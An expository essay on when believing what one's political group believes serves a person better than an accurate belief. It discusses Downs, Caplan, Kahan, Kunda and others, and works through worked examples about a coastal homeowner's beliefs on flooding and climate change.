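# Epistemic and instrumental rationality in political belief: when a group's belief serves a person better than an accurate one

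## What do epistemic and instrumental rationality each ask of a belief?

Epistemic and instrumental rationality are two standards for judging how people think. Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs in ways that follow the evidence and tend toward truth. Instrumental rationality means choosing effective ways to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are. In most of life, meeting one standard helps a person meet the other, but political belief may be an exception. An ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change, gun control or trade have almost no effect on policy or on that citizen's own safety, but they can matter a good deal to friends and allies. The economists Anthony Downs and Bryan Caplan, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and the philosopher Daniel Williams have all contributed to the argument that, for this reason, people may serve their own goals by believing what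 their group believes, whether or not it is true.

A woman who owns a house near the coast can illustrate both standards. She has one belief about whether her street floods and another about what is causing global warming.

### What the two standards ask

Epistemic rationality concerns how a person arrives at a belief and what she does when new evidence comes in. Suppose a homeowner studies the official flood map, talks to neighbors who have lived there for decades, and concludes that the street is safe. She has reasoned well, even if the map contains an error and her belief is false. A neighbor who believes the street is safe because he has just put his savings into a house there may be right, but he has reasoned badly. Similarly, someone who accepts that human activity is warming the planet only to fit in with her friends has a true belief but poor grounds for it. Taking her friends' word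 can be a way of following the evidence if they have a record of being right about such things, but she fails the epistemic standard if she would side with them regardless of their record.

Instrumental rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). This standard does not rank the ends. A madman who wants to start a nuclear war, and knows which button will start it, acts coherently when he decides to press it. Philosophers disagree about whether he has any reason to press it, because some think reasons come from what is valuable and others think they come from what a person wants. The argument about political belief takes the homeowner's goals as given, including her goal of keeping her friends.

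Applying this standard to a belief takes care because the encyclopedia entry treats means as actions, choices and intentions. The homeowner can decide to buy sandbags, but she cannot decide in the same way to believe that her street is dry. She can decide what to read, whom to ask and when to stop checking. So a writer who calls a belief instrumentally rational may mean that having the belief serves the person's goals, or that the person's way of handling evidence does. Philosophers dispute whether either one makes the belief itself rational.

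### Why they usually agree

People act on their beliefs, and acting on false ones tends to defeat their goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic fits her desire and her belief, but it won't get her a gin and tonic. Philosophers disagree about whether her belief gives her a reason to mix the drink, but on any of their theories a true belief would have served her better.

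The same is true for the homeowner, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage, the true chance of one is 2% a year, and insurance costs $1,000 a year. Her expected loss without insurance is $2,000 a year, so she should buy it. If she wrongly puts the chance at 0.2%, she will calculate an expected loss of $200, decline the policy, and end up $1,000 a year worse off on average. If the true chance is 0.2% and she believes it is 2%, she will pay $1,000 a year for protection worth $200. An accurate belief about the risk saves her money, so she has good reason to study the flood map carefully.

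Caplan opens a chapter of his 2007 book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* with an observation of this kind from René Descartes. Descartes expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about matters where bad judgment would seriously harm them than in a scholar's speculations, which have no practical effect.

### Where they come apart

The homeowner's belief about the causes of global warming is more like the scholar's speculations. If she is wrong, she may vote differently or buy a different car. But Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, argues that one ordinary person's actions as a voter, consumer or participant in debate are too small to affect the climate or climate policy. Her mistake therefore doesn't put her or anyone she cares about at greater risk.

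The two standards diverge under a fairly narrow condition, when either none of a person's choices depend on the belief or the choices that do turn out the same for her whether it is true or false. Epistemic rationality still requires her to follow the evidence, but she has little instrumental reason to. If her friends would think less of her for disagreeing with them, she has an instrumental reason to agree. A coastal engineer designing a sea wall, by contrast, has an instrumental reason to be accurate about warming, because its causes and likely course affect how high the wall should be.

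The homeowner's two beliefs are logically connected. If human emissions are warming the planet and continue, the sea will keep rising, which matters to someone with a thirty-year mortgage on the coast. There is some evidence that people nonetheless keep the two subjects apart. Kahan reports a 2013 survey of about 1,500 people in four southeast Florida counties, where Kahan was on a research team helping local governments communicate climate science. Residents divided along political lines over global warming just as other Americans did, but they overwhelmingly agreed that state and local officials should help identify ways to reduce the risk from rising seas, and that communities should protect their drinking water from storm surges. Those points of agreement were about what governments should do, so they are only indirect evidence of what residents believed about the water itself. Still,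 this is roughly the pattern to expect if people think about local flooding in order to cope with it and about global warming partly for some other purpose.

### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for fitting one's assessment of evidence to a goal other than accuracy. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals, and most later work relies on this distinction. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer. The homeowner has an accuracy goal when she is deciding whether to insure the house. If she is trying to sell it and would like to think of herself as an honest seller, she has a directional goal because she wants to believe that the street is dry.

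Accuracy goals change how people think. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to judge guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to have to justify their views gave less undue weight to whatever they had read first. The expectation helped only when it came before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they processed the evidence and not just how they presented their answers. But in several other studies, biases persisted despite incentives or instructions to be accurate. In one case, people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by useless information than others were, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information they had.

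Directional goals have limits. According to Kunda, people cannot believe something merely because they want to. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, try to build a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They do not notice that the search was selective. The homeowner who is selling may remember the dry winters, forget the wet one, and feel that she has been fair. If there were two inches of water in the kitchen, she probably could not go on believing that the house stays dry.

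Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for reasoning driven by either accuracy goals or directional goals. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that researchers now usually reserve the term for cases in which directional goals outweigh accuracy goals. They also argue that the two motives are separate and that both can be strong at once. A person can badly want to know the truth about the climate and also badly want it to match what her friends believe. So evidence that someone has a directional goal is not evidence that they are indifferent to the truth.

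### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists also divide thinking by effort into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A standard puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is five cents. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013), 13% of 1,750 American adults got it right.

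Deliberate, System 2 thinking can serve a directional goal as well as accuracy. A lawyer writing a brief, for example, thinks slowly and carefully to support a conclusion the client has already picked. The bat-and-ball problem encourages the view that System 2 aims at accuracy and that bias comes from System 1, because nobody has a stake in the price of the ball. A good part of Kahan's work rests on the hypothesis that in politics, deliberate thought often serves directional goals.

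### Identity-protective cognition and expressive utility

Kahan is mainly concerned with identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning whose directional goal is to keep one's standing in, or sense of belonging to, a valued group. In his account, it starts when people come to associate a factual claim with membership in such a group. A member who rejects the claim may then look untrustworthy or stupid to people she relies on for emotional and material support, so she has an unconscious motive to resist evidence against the group's position. According to *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, people therefore credit and dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that match the predominant beliefs in their group.

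Expressive utility is the benefit a person gets from what a belief shows about who she is and whose side she is on. The homeowner may get a fair amount of it from her opinion about global warming, but she gets almost none from her opinion about flooding on her street, because neither political party has a position on that flooding.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Downs reasoned that since one vote almost never decides an election, most voters have little to gain from the effort of becoming informed, a condition now known as rational ignorance. Caplan found this explanation incomplete. In his Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), which previewed the book, he wrote that ignorant people ought to be unsure of themselves, whereas many voters lean toward the same false beliefs, hold them confidently and get angry when contradicted. He proposed that voters are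 rationally irrational, meaning that they relax their standards of evidence where being wrong does them little harm. He had already modeled this irrationality in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001) as something people consume more of when error harms them less. Caplan stressed the emotional appeal of the beliefs themselves, such as the comfort of blaming foreigners for economic trouble. In a series of papers from 2012 to 2017, Kahan kept the premise that error does the believer little harm but stressed a different benefit, the believer's ties to other people.

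### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different kinds of support: that a group's belief benefits the person who holds it, that the benefit explains why she holds it, and that holding it is rational. All three appear within a few paragraphs in Kahan's short statement of the argument, *Is politically motivated reasoning rational?* (Cultural Cognition Project).

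Whether the belief benefits her depends on its consequences. These depend partly on what happens to people who dissent, and whether the homeowner's friends would drop her over climate change or only tease her. They also depend on whether she has to believe what her friends believe. If keeping quiet or pretending to agree would work just as well, the benefit comes from what she says, and she could keep an accurate belief to herself. Kahan suggests that the surest way to convince others that one holds a belief is to hold it, which is plausible for close friends and less so for acquaintances.

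A belief can win someone approval without that approval being the reason she holds it. The homeowner may agree with her friends because they all read the same newspapers, and their approval may be a by-product. For approval to explain her belief, something has to connect the two, such as an unconscious motive or a habit of mind that earlier approval has reinforced. Kahan asks readers to suppose that social pressures favor styles of reasoning that yield expressive utility, and then derives predictions from that supposition. Kunda recounts an older version of the problem, which applied to research on motivated reasoning in general. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people who reached flattering conclusions about themselves might have found those conclusions more plausible, given what they already believed. A social motive can also explain a belief that brings no social benefit, since people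 may conform out of fear of a rejection that would never have come.

Whether such a belief is rational depends partly on the standard applied, so experiments alone cannot settle it. The homeowner's belief might benefit her, and she might hold it for that reason, but it could still be a failure of epistemic rationality. In *The expressive rationality of inaccurate perceptions*, Kahan (2017) accepts that identity-protective cognition produces inaccurate perceptions but denies that rationality is the same thing as forming accurate beliefs. In *The very idea of rational irrationality*, Paulson considers someone who would lose from cuts to welfare spending but who, by supporting them, enjoys the thought of being a rugged individualist. Paulson objects that an explanation that presents this person as rational would have to survive the person's own reflection on it, and that this one cannot.

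## Why can a false political belief cost its holder nothing and the public a great deal?

The homeowner bears the cost herself if she is wrong about flooding on her street, but other people bear nearly all of it if she is wrong about global warming or what tariffs do to wages. Economists distinguish the private cost of an action, which falls on the person who takes it, from its social cost, which is the harm to everyone, including that person. Caplan illustrates the difference with car exhaust. A driver might be willing to pay only a tenth of a cent to be rid of his own emissions. If they bother 999,999 other people just as much, their social cost is $1,000, a million times the private cost. Caplan argues that a false political belief resembles exhaust when the believer is one voter among millions.

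### Rational ignorance

Downs made the first part of this argument in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957). He began with the rule that an act is worth doing if its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. The cost of political information is mostly the time it takes to find and absorb, and its return is any improvement it makes to a decision. Reading reviews gets a shopper a better refrigerator, but studying the parties' platforms gets a voter a better government only if her vote decides the election. In a large electorate that is so unlikely that even a trivial cost outweighs the return, however much she would lose under the wrong party. Downs concluded that it is irrational for most citizens to acquire political information in order to vote well.

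Downs allowed that people pick up some political knowledge without effort, from small talk or the radio on the drive to work. He also listed four reasons a rational person might seek out more: she may enjoy being informed, expect an extremely close election, want to influence other people's votes, or be lobbying the government.

One objection is that people cannot judge the worth of information they have not seen. Caplan answered it in a reply to the political scientists Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman, which he excerpted in Econlib's *Critical Review* (2009). He pointed out that almost everyone deletes spam email unread, and nobody considers it a philosophical error. The analogy seems fair for a voter who cares only about her own interests, because her small chance of casting the deciding vote limits what any political fact can be worth to her, whatever it turns out to be.

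### Caplan's demand curve

Rational ignorance explains why people lack knowledge, but Caplan also wanted to explain why they are confidently wrong. In his model, people have preferences about what to believe. A nationalist enjoys thinking that foreign products are overpriced junk, and a surgeon takes pride in thinking that he operates well while drunk. False beliefs also differ in how much they harm the people who hold them. If they act on their beliefs, the nationalist overpays for inferior goods, while the surgeon ruins his career.

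Caplan combines the two in a demand curve like the one economists draw for oranges. The horizontal axis shows how far a person's belief departs from the unbiased one, and the vertical axis shows the price, which is the wealth she gives up by departing one unit further. As the price falls, she consumes more irrationality. Someone with no taste for irrationality has a vertical line at zero, which Caplan says most economists assume by default. He is more interested in a person whose curve almost touches that line. She consumes practically no irrationality at ordinary prices but a good deal when it is free, so she looks fully rational when she shops and much less rational when she votes.

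This can sound as if people work out the truth, weigh it against their comfort and then throw it away. Caplan says that the steps are usually tacit and that nobody has to know the truth first. People believe what feels best by default, stay alert for questions on which a mistake would be expensive, and raise their standards when they meet one. He calls this keeping rationality on "standby". (Some philosophers doubt that anyone can adopt a belief because it pays, and press the point with a puzzle about intending to drink a toxin.)

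Caplan's examples are suggestive. Students in his introductory economics course got angry when he linked unemployment to excessive wages, but they did not ask for a million dollars a year when they applied for jobs. People who are certain that poverty in poor countries will get worse tend to become less certain when someone offers them a bet. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko's crank biology, which damaged Soviet farming, but he protected the physicists because he wanted an atomic bomb. Caplan concedes that examples cannot prove him right, and these may have other explanations, such as a person refusing a bet because she dislikes gambling.

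Experiments on incentives give the model less support. A review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, which Caplan discusses, covered 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no effect on average performance, and no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality just by raising incentives. Caplan replies that these experiments lasted a few hours at most, too short for people to take classes or seek advice, and that volunteers are often trying their best already. Most of the experiments also avoided politics and religion, where people may want to reach a wrong answer. These are reasonable explanations of why the experiments might have missed the effect, but they don't show that it exists. For that, Caplan relies mostly on everyday observation. Donald Wittman, one of his main critics among economists, agrees in *Reply to Caplan*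 (2005) that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when they lose little by it, and adds that irrationality and ignorance are often hard to tell apart.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*, wondered why voters don't take their errors much further. Many people believe in astrology, but few demand that their leaders govern by it. Caplan's chapter offers a partial answer. He compares the voter to a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who eats until he is full, and notes that nobody gorges on free pizza if he hates Italian food. Similarly, people adopt only the errors that appeal to them. If so, we can predict where people will be careless from how much their errors would hurt them, but we can predict little about which false beliefs they will hold. The model needs a separate account of what people want from their beliefs, and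 Caplan and Kahan emphasize different wants.

People whose political errors do them little harm may also vote for a harmful policy without holding false beliefs about it. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky had earlier proposed that people vote much as football fans cheer, to express loyalty and without expecting to affect the result. Such a voter could support a tariff out of patriotism while knowing that it will make the country poorer. Caplan accepts that this is possible but thinks it is uncommon, because few people who favor protectionism think it harms the economy. They believe it works, and many would lose their enthusiasm if they stopped believing that.

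### The price of a mistaken vote

Caplan expresses the cost of error to a voter as *pD*, where *D* is how much more she would pay for the better policy than for the worse one, and *p* is the probability that her vote decides between them. He treats *p* as zero in an election with millions of voters. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimated this probability for the 2008 American presidential election, using polls from the week before. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need that state to win by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and the national average was one in 60 million. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, also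 estimated about one in 10 million for close national elections such as the one in 1992, with roughly a tenfold difference among states.

An example with invented dollar amounts shows how little the homeowner can expect to lose by being wrong. Suppose she lives in Virginia, where her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and a false belief about trade leads her to vote for a candidate whose policies would cost her $10,000. Her expected loss from the error is a tenth of a cent. Suppose also that disagreeing with her friends about trade has a 1% chance of ending a friendship worth $5,000 to her. The expected cost of disagreeing is $50, which is 50,000 times as much. In a state with average odds of a deciding vote, her expected loss from the error would be about a sixtieth of a cent.

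Even these figures are too high for a committed partisan, whose vote may not depend on the belief. Wittman offers the testable hypothesis that strong supporters of a candidate hold biased beliefs in that candidate's favor but would rarely switch sides if they learned the truth. If so, their errors do them no harm as voters and would do the public less harm than Caplan supposes, because an error that changes nobody's vote does not affect who wins.

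Caplan extended his argument from votes to opinion polls, reasoning that politicians respond to polls but hardly ever to one person's answer. Kahan's version also covers what ordinary people buy and what they say in public discussion. It does not apply to popular broadcasters or senators, because they can move many votes, which is one of Downs's four reasons to become informed.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

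Political errors that don't hurt the people who make them would be harmless to the public too if they were random. Suppose 90% of voters know nothing about a policy and choose by tossing a coin, while the other 10% know which option is better. The uninformed voters split evenly, giving each option 45% of the total vote, and the informed voters raise the better option's share to 55%. Political scientists call this the Miracle of Aggregation. It fails if enough of the uninformed lean toward the worse option. If 60% of them favor it, it wins with 54% of the vote.

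Caplan argues that the public's errors lean the same way, at least about economics. In Cato Unbound he cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, while only 14% named Social Security. For questions that budget figures cannot settle, he compared the public's answers with those of economists. In the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, 47% of the public said that "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. Economists' comfortable lives and politics do not seem to explain most of the gap, since adjusting for income, job security, race and gender reduced it only mildly, and adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly larger.

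Friedman, who also took part in the Cato Unbound exchange, thought that ignorance explained the pattern better. He recalled a conference in honor of Peter Bauer, an economist who considered foreign aid counterproductive. Participants speculated about why Scandinavians kept giving aid, and one suggestion was that it made them feel good. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish. Caplan returned to his point that people who merely lacked information would be grateful, rather than angry, to get it for free.

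The dispute matters for how to describe voters, but less for whether their errors cancel out. If the right answer is counterintuitive, people who have never heard the case for it will tend to make the same mistake, whether or not they are emotionally attached to their view. Errors need only tend in the same direction to harm policy.

Caplan worries about a majority that agrees on something false, while Kahan worries that groups whose errors lean in opposite directions will keep the public from accepting the best available evidence, or delay it until too late to protect the public's common interests. Opposite errors might average out in a survey, but a legislature in which each side disputes the other's facts can still fail to act.

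Voters' errors harm the public only if they affect policy. Lomasky objected that Americans in federal elections choose candidates, not policies, and that many cannot name their own representative, so they have little control over what that person does about immigration or Swiss cheese imports. Caplan answered that politicians still gain by taking the popular side, because a minority of voters are paying attention, and he challenged his critics to name existing policies that most people oppose. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, likewise describes politicians giving ill-informed voters the harmful policies they ask for. Lomasky's objection probably applies more to cheese imports than to immigration or climate change, which voters hear about constantly.

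### The risk-perception commons

Downs had already seen that this leaves everyone worse off. If most voters understood which policies served them, governments would have to adopt those policies, and people who had learned nothing would benefit as much as those who had studied. So each person does best by leaving the studying to others. Downs wrote that being well informed is "collectively rational, but individually irrational". Governments solve the same problem for national defense by making everyone pay taxes. They cannot make everyone well informed, because nobody agrees on how much a citizen should know or how to measure it, and the interference in people's lives would probably do more harm than good. According to Downs, no democracy had done more than require civics and history classes.

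Kahan calls his version of this problem the tragedy of the risk-perception commons, after the story of herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding another cow, but together they ruin the grass. For Kahan, the shared resource is public recognition of the best evidence about common dangers.

A payoff table with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that agreeing with her friends is worth 10 points to the homeowner. Sound policy is worth 100 points to each person, but a country gets it only if most people follow the evidence. Her choice alone does not affect the policy.

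| The homeowner's choice | If most other people follow the evidence | If most other people conform to their groups |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the evidence | 100 | 0 |
| She conforms to her group | 110 | 10 |

Each person gets 10 points more by conforming to their group's belief, whatever other people do. So they all conform and get 10 points each, when they could have had 100.

The table assumes that her friends would go on rewarding the group's old position even if most people had given it up, which may not be realistic. Caplan imagines a castaway who can believe anything he likes about history until a second person washes ashore, after which odd views may lose him some respect. Caplan notes that the danger is in being different, whether or not the castaway is right. If the homeowner's friends all followed the evidence, she would fit in by following it too, and the left-hand column would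 favor doing so. There would then be a good stable outcome and a bad one, and the difficulty would be getting from the bad one to the good one.

Kahan's remarks in a fragment published by the Cultural Cognition Project fit this second reading fairly well. He argues that the threat to everyone's welfare does not change any individual's incentives, and that only an outside change to the link between factual positions and group membership can change them. The dilemma in the table continues as long as that link remains.

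### The voter who cares about strangers

So far the voter has counted only her own losses. Suppose instead that the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, or $300 billion in total, and that she cares about all of them as much as herself. With the same one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected value of voting correctly is $30,000, so by her own values a careless vote is a costly mistake.

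This result does not depend on the particular numbers. In a passage in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, while the total benefit to the country rises in proportion to its population. The two effects offset each other, so one vote can be worth as much in a large country as in a small one. The argument does need a competitive race. In work presented in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Ord argues that the chance cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters unless the outcome is a foregone conclusion. The philosophical paper *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* defends voting on similar grounds, provided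 that the average social benefit of electing the better candidate is at least twice the individual's cost of voting.

Few people value a stranger's money as highly as their own. In a 2006 exchange on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, Ilya Somin assumed that a voter values benefits to fellow citizens at a thousandth of benefits to herself. That reduces the $30,000 in the example to $30. Jim Lindgren objected that multiplying even this small weight by 300 million people, as Somin does, leads to the strange result that the voter cares about other Americans' total welfare 300,000 times as much as her own. Lindgren may be right that people do not add up their concern for strangers in this way. Someone who feels the same sympathy for a million people as for a thousand has much less reason to get her vote right than the multiplication implies.

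Kahan can partly answer this, because he claimed only that her mistake does not endanger her or anyone she cares about. His claim holds if those people are her family and friends. If five people stand to lose $1,000 each, the expected cost of her error is a twentieth of a cent. But the claim fails if she cares about the whole country, as many people say they do.

Caplan agrees that voters are mostly unselfish, as his model predicts. He writes in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that people will be "less selfish as voters than as consumers", since voting generously requires almost no personal sacrifice. But a voter gets the feeling of having helped whether or not the policy helps anyone. Finding out whether it does would take time and might spoil the feeling. Gelman makes the compatible point that the social benefit can determine how people vote even if they don't perceive it accurately. So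 the altruistic calculation may explain turnout better than it explains what voters believe.

Confidence further weakens the incentive to check a belief, even if the person is confident only because she has never checked it. If the homeowner is 99% sure that her candidate is better for the country, she can expect to gain at most 1% of $30,000, or $300, by checking. Somin's discount reduces that to 30 cents.

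These replies explain why a well-meaning voter might neglect the evidence, but they do not show that doing so serves her goals. If one of those goals is to make other people better off, and she gives it more than a slight weight, careless beliefs about policy work against her own goals. The claim that political error does the believer no harm must therefore be limited to her own interests and those of the people close to her.

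### Do people act as if their votes were negligible?

Caplan's critics have also pointed out that people who believed their votes did not count would have little reason to vote, or to avoid minor-party candidates for fear of wasting a vote. If voters think they might decide the election, they will also think their mistakes could affect them, and the model no longer explains why they are careless.

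Caplan replies that behavior shows otherwise. People say that every vote matters, but when governments taxed voting, turnout fell significantly. He guesses that a charge of a couple of hundred dollars would cut turnout in an American presidential election from 50% to 5%. This evidence also bears on the altruistic calculation. Someone in a swing state who gave strangers' interests full weight should be willing to pay thousands of dollars to vote, while someone who applied Somin's discount would pay about $30. But poll taxes are a poor test, because they kept out people who could not afford to pay, and Southern states used them alongside other measures to stop Black citizens from voting.

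The selfish version of the argument holds even if people greatly overestimate their chance of deciding an election. If the homeowner thinks her chance is one in 10,000, a thousand times too high, a $10,000 loss still has an expected cost of only $1. Kahan's version is even less vulnerable to overestimation because it does not require people to estimate anything, only to have had more trouble from disagreeing with their friends than from being wrong about the climate. But a voter who cares fully about strangers and makes the same overestimate would value a correct vote at $30 million, so she should be studying hard.

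### Beliefs that guide private choices

Some contested beliefs can harm the people who hold them, because people act on them at home. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Tragedy of the Science-Communications Commons*, a summary of a lecture by Kahan, lists the HPV vaccine alongside climate change and gun control as subjects of public controversy over science. The vaccine protects against a virus that can cause cervical cancer. A parent's opinion about whether schools should require it has almost no effect on the law, but her opinion about whether it is safe may decide whether her daughter gets it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going without the vaccine adds one chance in a thousand of a cancer that the parent would pay $1 million to prevent. The expected cost of wrongly rejecting the vaccine is then $1,000, a million times the cost of the homeowner's mistaken vote. Similarly, a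 false belief about gun control may do a parent no harm, but if she wrongly believes that a loaded gun makes her home safer and keeps one there, she puts her small children at risk.

Kahan could reply that these are different beliefs, or at least that people use them differently. He holds that people engage with information about a risk for two separate purposes, to use scientific knowledge and to enjoy belonging to a group. A parent might repeat her friends' doubts about vaccine mandates and still take her daughter to be vaccinated. Caplan would expect her standards of reasoning to rise when she makes the appointment. But if she refuses the vaccine because of what her friends believe, neither Kahan nor Caplan can say that the belief did her no harm. Her friends' approval might still matter more to her than the added risk, but someone would have to show this by comparing the actual size of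 both, and her daughter bears most of the risk.

The philosopher David Estlund, another participant in the Cato Unbound exchange, added that private choices can also harm other people. If many consumers thought that peach pits cured cancer better than chemotherapy, he wrote, everyone would suffer from the lost lives. Consumers who underestimate global warming also contribute to harm that falls mostly on others. Political errors, for their part, can harm the people who make them.

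## What does a person gain from believing what their group believes?

When a false political belief does its holder almost no harm, even a small benefit can make it worth having. Writers on the subject have proposed several such benefits. A person may enjoy feeling that she belongs to her group, escape the penalties for disagreeing with it, or win her allies' trust by showing whose side she is on. She may also find the belief comforting for reasons unrelated to other people. Some of these benefits require sincere belief, but for others it may be enough to profess it.

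### Belonging and punishment

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton modeled both belonging and punishment in *Economics and Identity* (2000). In their model, people get utility from their identities as well as from money and goods. Each social category comes with ideas about how its members should behave. A member who behaves differently feels less like a real member and unsettles other members, who may make an effort to punish her.

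Akerlof and Kranton wrote about actions, but their model extends easily to stating a belief. Suppose the homeowner's friends think humans have little to do with global warming, and she would gain 10 points of satisfaction from telling them what the evidence shows. She would lose 4 points by speaking up, because she would feel less like one of them. A friend would also lose 3 points, because her words would unsettle the friend's own sense of membership. The friend can recover those 3 points by rebuking her, but would lose 1 point in doing so, and the homeowner would lose 8. Since 1 is less than 3, the friend would rebuke her. The homeowner would lose 12 points by speaking and gain only 10, so she keeps quiet. If the friend would lose more than 3 points by rebuking her, the friend would not do it, and she would speak.

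Nobody in this example gets punished, because the threat is enough. Penalties may be rare in the groups where people fear them most, which makes them hard to study. The homeowner can avoid the rebuke by saying nothing, but if she privately disagrees with her friends, she may still feel less like one of them. To avoid that, she would have to share their belief.

### Beliefs as signals

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser is more interested in what a belief communicates to other people. In *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (2021), he defines a signal as something designed or selected to convey information, so that a receiver will detect it and behave differently. A peacock's tail is a standard example. Other people cannot see a belief directly, but they infer it from what the believer says and does, and treat her differently as a result. If she denies climate change, an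 American listener may conclude that she is a Republican and guess whose side she will take in other disputes, which helps the listener decide whether to trust her or count on her help.

When people respond well to a belief, those who hold it have a reason to keep it and others have a reason to copy it. Funkhouser argues that a belief can acquire the function of signaling something about the believer in this way. He attributes most such signals to culture or individual learning, and fewer to biological evolution. Only beliefs that people share and discuss are good candidates for signals, which rules out beliefs about the best route home from work.

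In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams argues that people sometimes form beliefs because of unconscious expectations about how others will react, and that others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. Funkhouser came to his own view partly through the biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed that people deceive themselves so they can deceive others better. On Trivers's account, the believer benefits when other people adopt her belief. Funkhouser notes on the website for his book project, *The Signaling Mind*, that she can also benefit when they don't, as long as they treat her better for having it.

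A belief can reveal loyalty even if people don't hold it for that purpose. Signaling theorists call such a belief a "cue", their word for anything that conveys information only incidentally. An accent, for example, reveals where someone grew up, but few people acquire one for that purpose. The homeowner's opinion about global warming might also be only a cue. To establish that it is a signal, a researcher would have to show that she would be less likely to hold it if her friends stopped caring about it.

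### Why not just pretend?

If allies reward a person for what she says, she could profess the group's belief and privately keep an accurate one. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams gives some reasons why this is harder than it sounds. A pretender has to remember which lies she has told and what other people think she believes, and she is likely to feel uncomfortably inauthentic. She may also get caught. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that sincere emotions make people more attractive as partners, because the outward signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, are hard to fake. If this extends to politics, a pretender might give herself away by failing to get angry at the right moment.

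Sincerely believing what the group believes can harm a person when the belief guides private choices such as vaccination, as Funkhouser notes of Covid skeptics in Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* (2022). Someone who only pretended to agree could mock the vaccine in front of the group and still get it. Sincere belief is therefore most likely to be better than pretending where acting on the belief does little harm and where people observe one another closely for years.

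Williams accepts that people often signal with statements they do not believe. In one American poll, 62% of Democrats said they would prefer a giant meteor extinguishing all human life to Donald Trump's re-election. Almost none of them can have meant it, but the answer still showed their loyalties. The argument for sincere belief therefore depends on how hard or risky it is to pretend, which probably varies a good deal between settings.

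### Do absurd beliefs make better signals?

Williams argues in *Signalling, Commitment, and Strategic Absurdities* (2022) that an absurd belief shows loyalty better than a sensible one. Wilkins proposes in *Costly Signaling and the Function of Denialism* (2018) that silly beliefs reliably identify a group's members because they are hard to fake.

Accepting an absurd belief can be better evidence of loyalty to a group than accepting a sensible one, partly because outsiders will hold the sensible belief too. Suppose half the people in a town are loyal to a group, and 95% of the loyal and 90% of the rest accept some sensible belief. Learning that a person accepts it raises the probability that she is loyal from 50% to only 51%. If 40% of the loyal and 1% of the rest accept an absurd belief, learning that she accepts it raises the probability from 50% to 98%.

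Professing an absurd belief can also hurt a person, because outsiders may ridicule or avoid them. Suppose this does 20 points of harm, and the group's acceptance is worth 50 points to someone committed to it but only 10 to someone who wants an occasional favor. The committed person gains 30 points overall by professing the belief, while the other would lose 10 and so does not profess it. The group can then treat professing the belief as evidence of commitment.

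Neither argument shows that the belief has to be absurd. A belief, true or false, indicates which group a person belongs to whenever one group holds it much more often than another. The evidence supports the belief that humans are warming the planet, for example, and in the United States holding that belief is also a clue to a person's politics. Ridicule only hurts people who care what outsiders think. Someone whose friends, relatives and coworkers all belong to the group gives up little by professing the belief, so professing it is weak evidence of her commitment.

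Absurd beliefs are also hard to hold. Williams agrees with Kunda that people can reason their way only to conclusions for which they can find plausible-sounding support. The more absurd a group's belief is, the more members will have to fake it, and the less it will fit an account based on sincere belief. Spreading falsehoods can also damage a person's standing with her own side. *Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2022) reports four experiments with 3,656 participants, in which sharing fake news hurt a source's reputation even when the story suited the participants' politics. The experiments measured trust rather than perceived loyalty, and people may well regard a friend as loyal but unreliable, though a group needs reliable members too.

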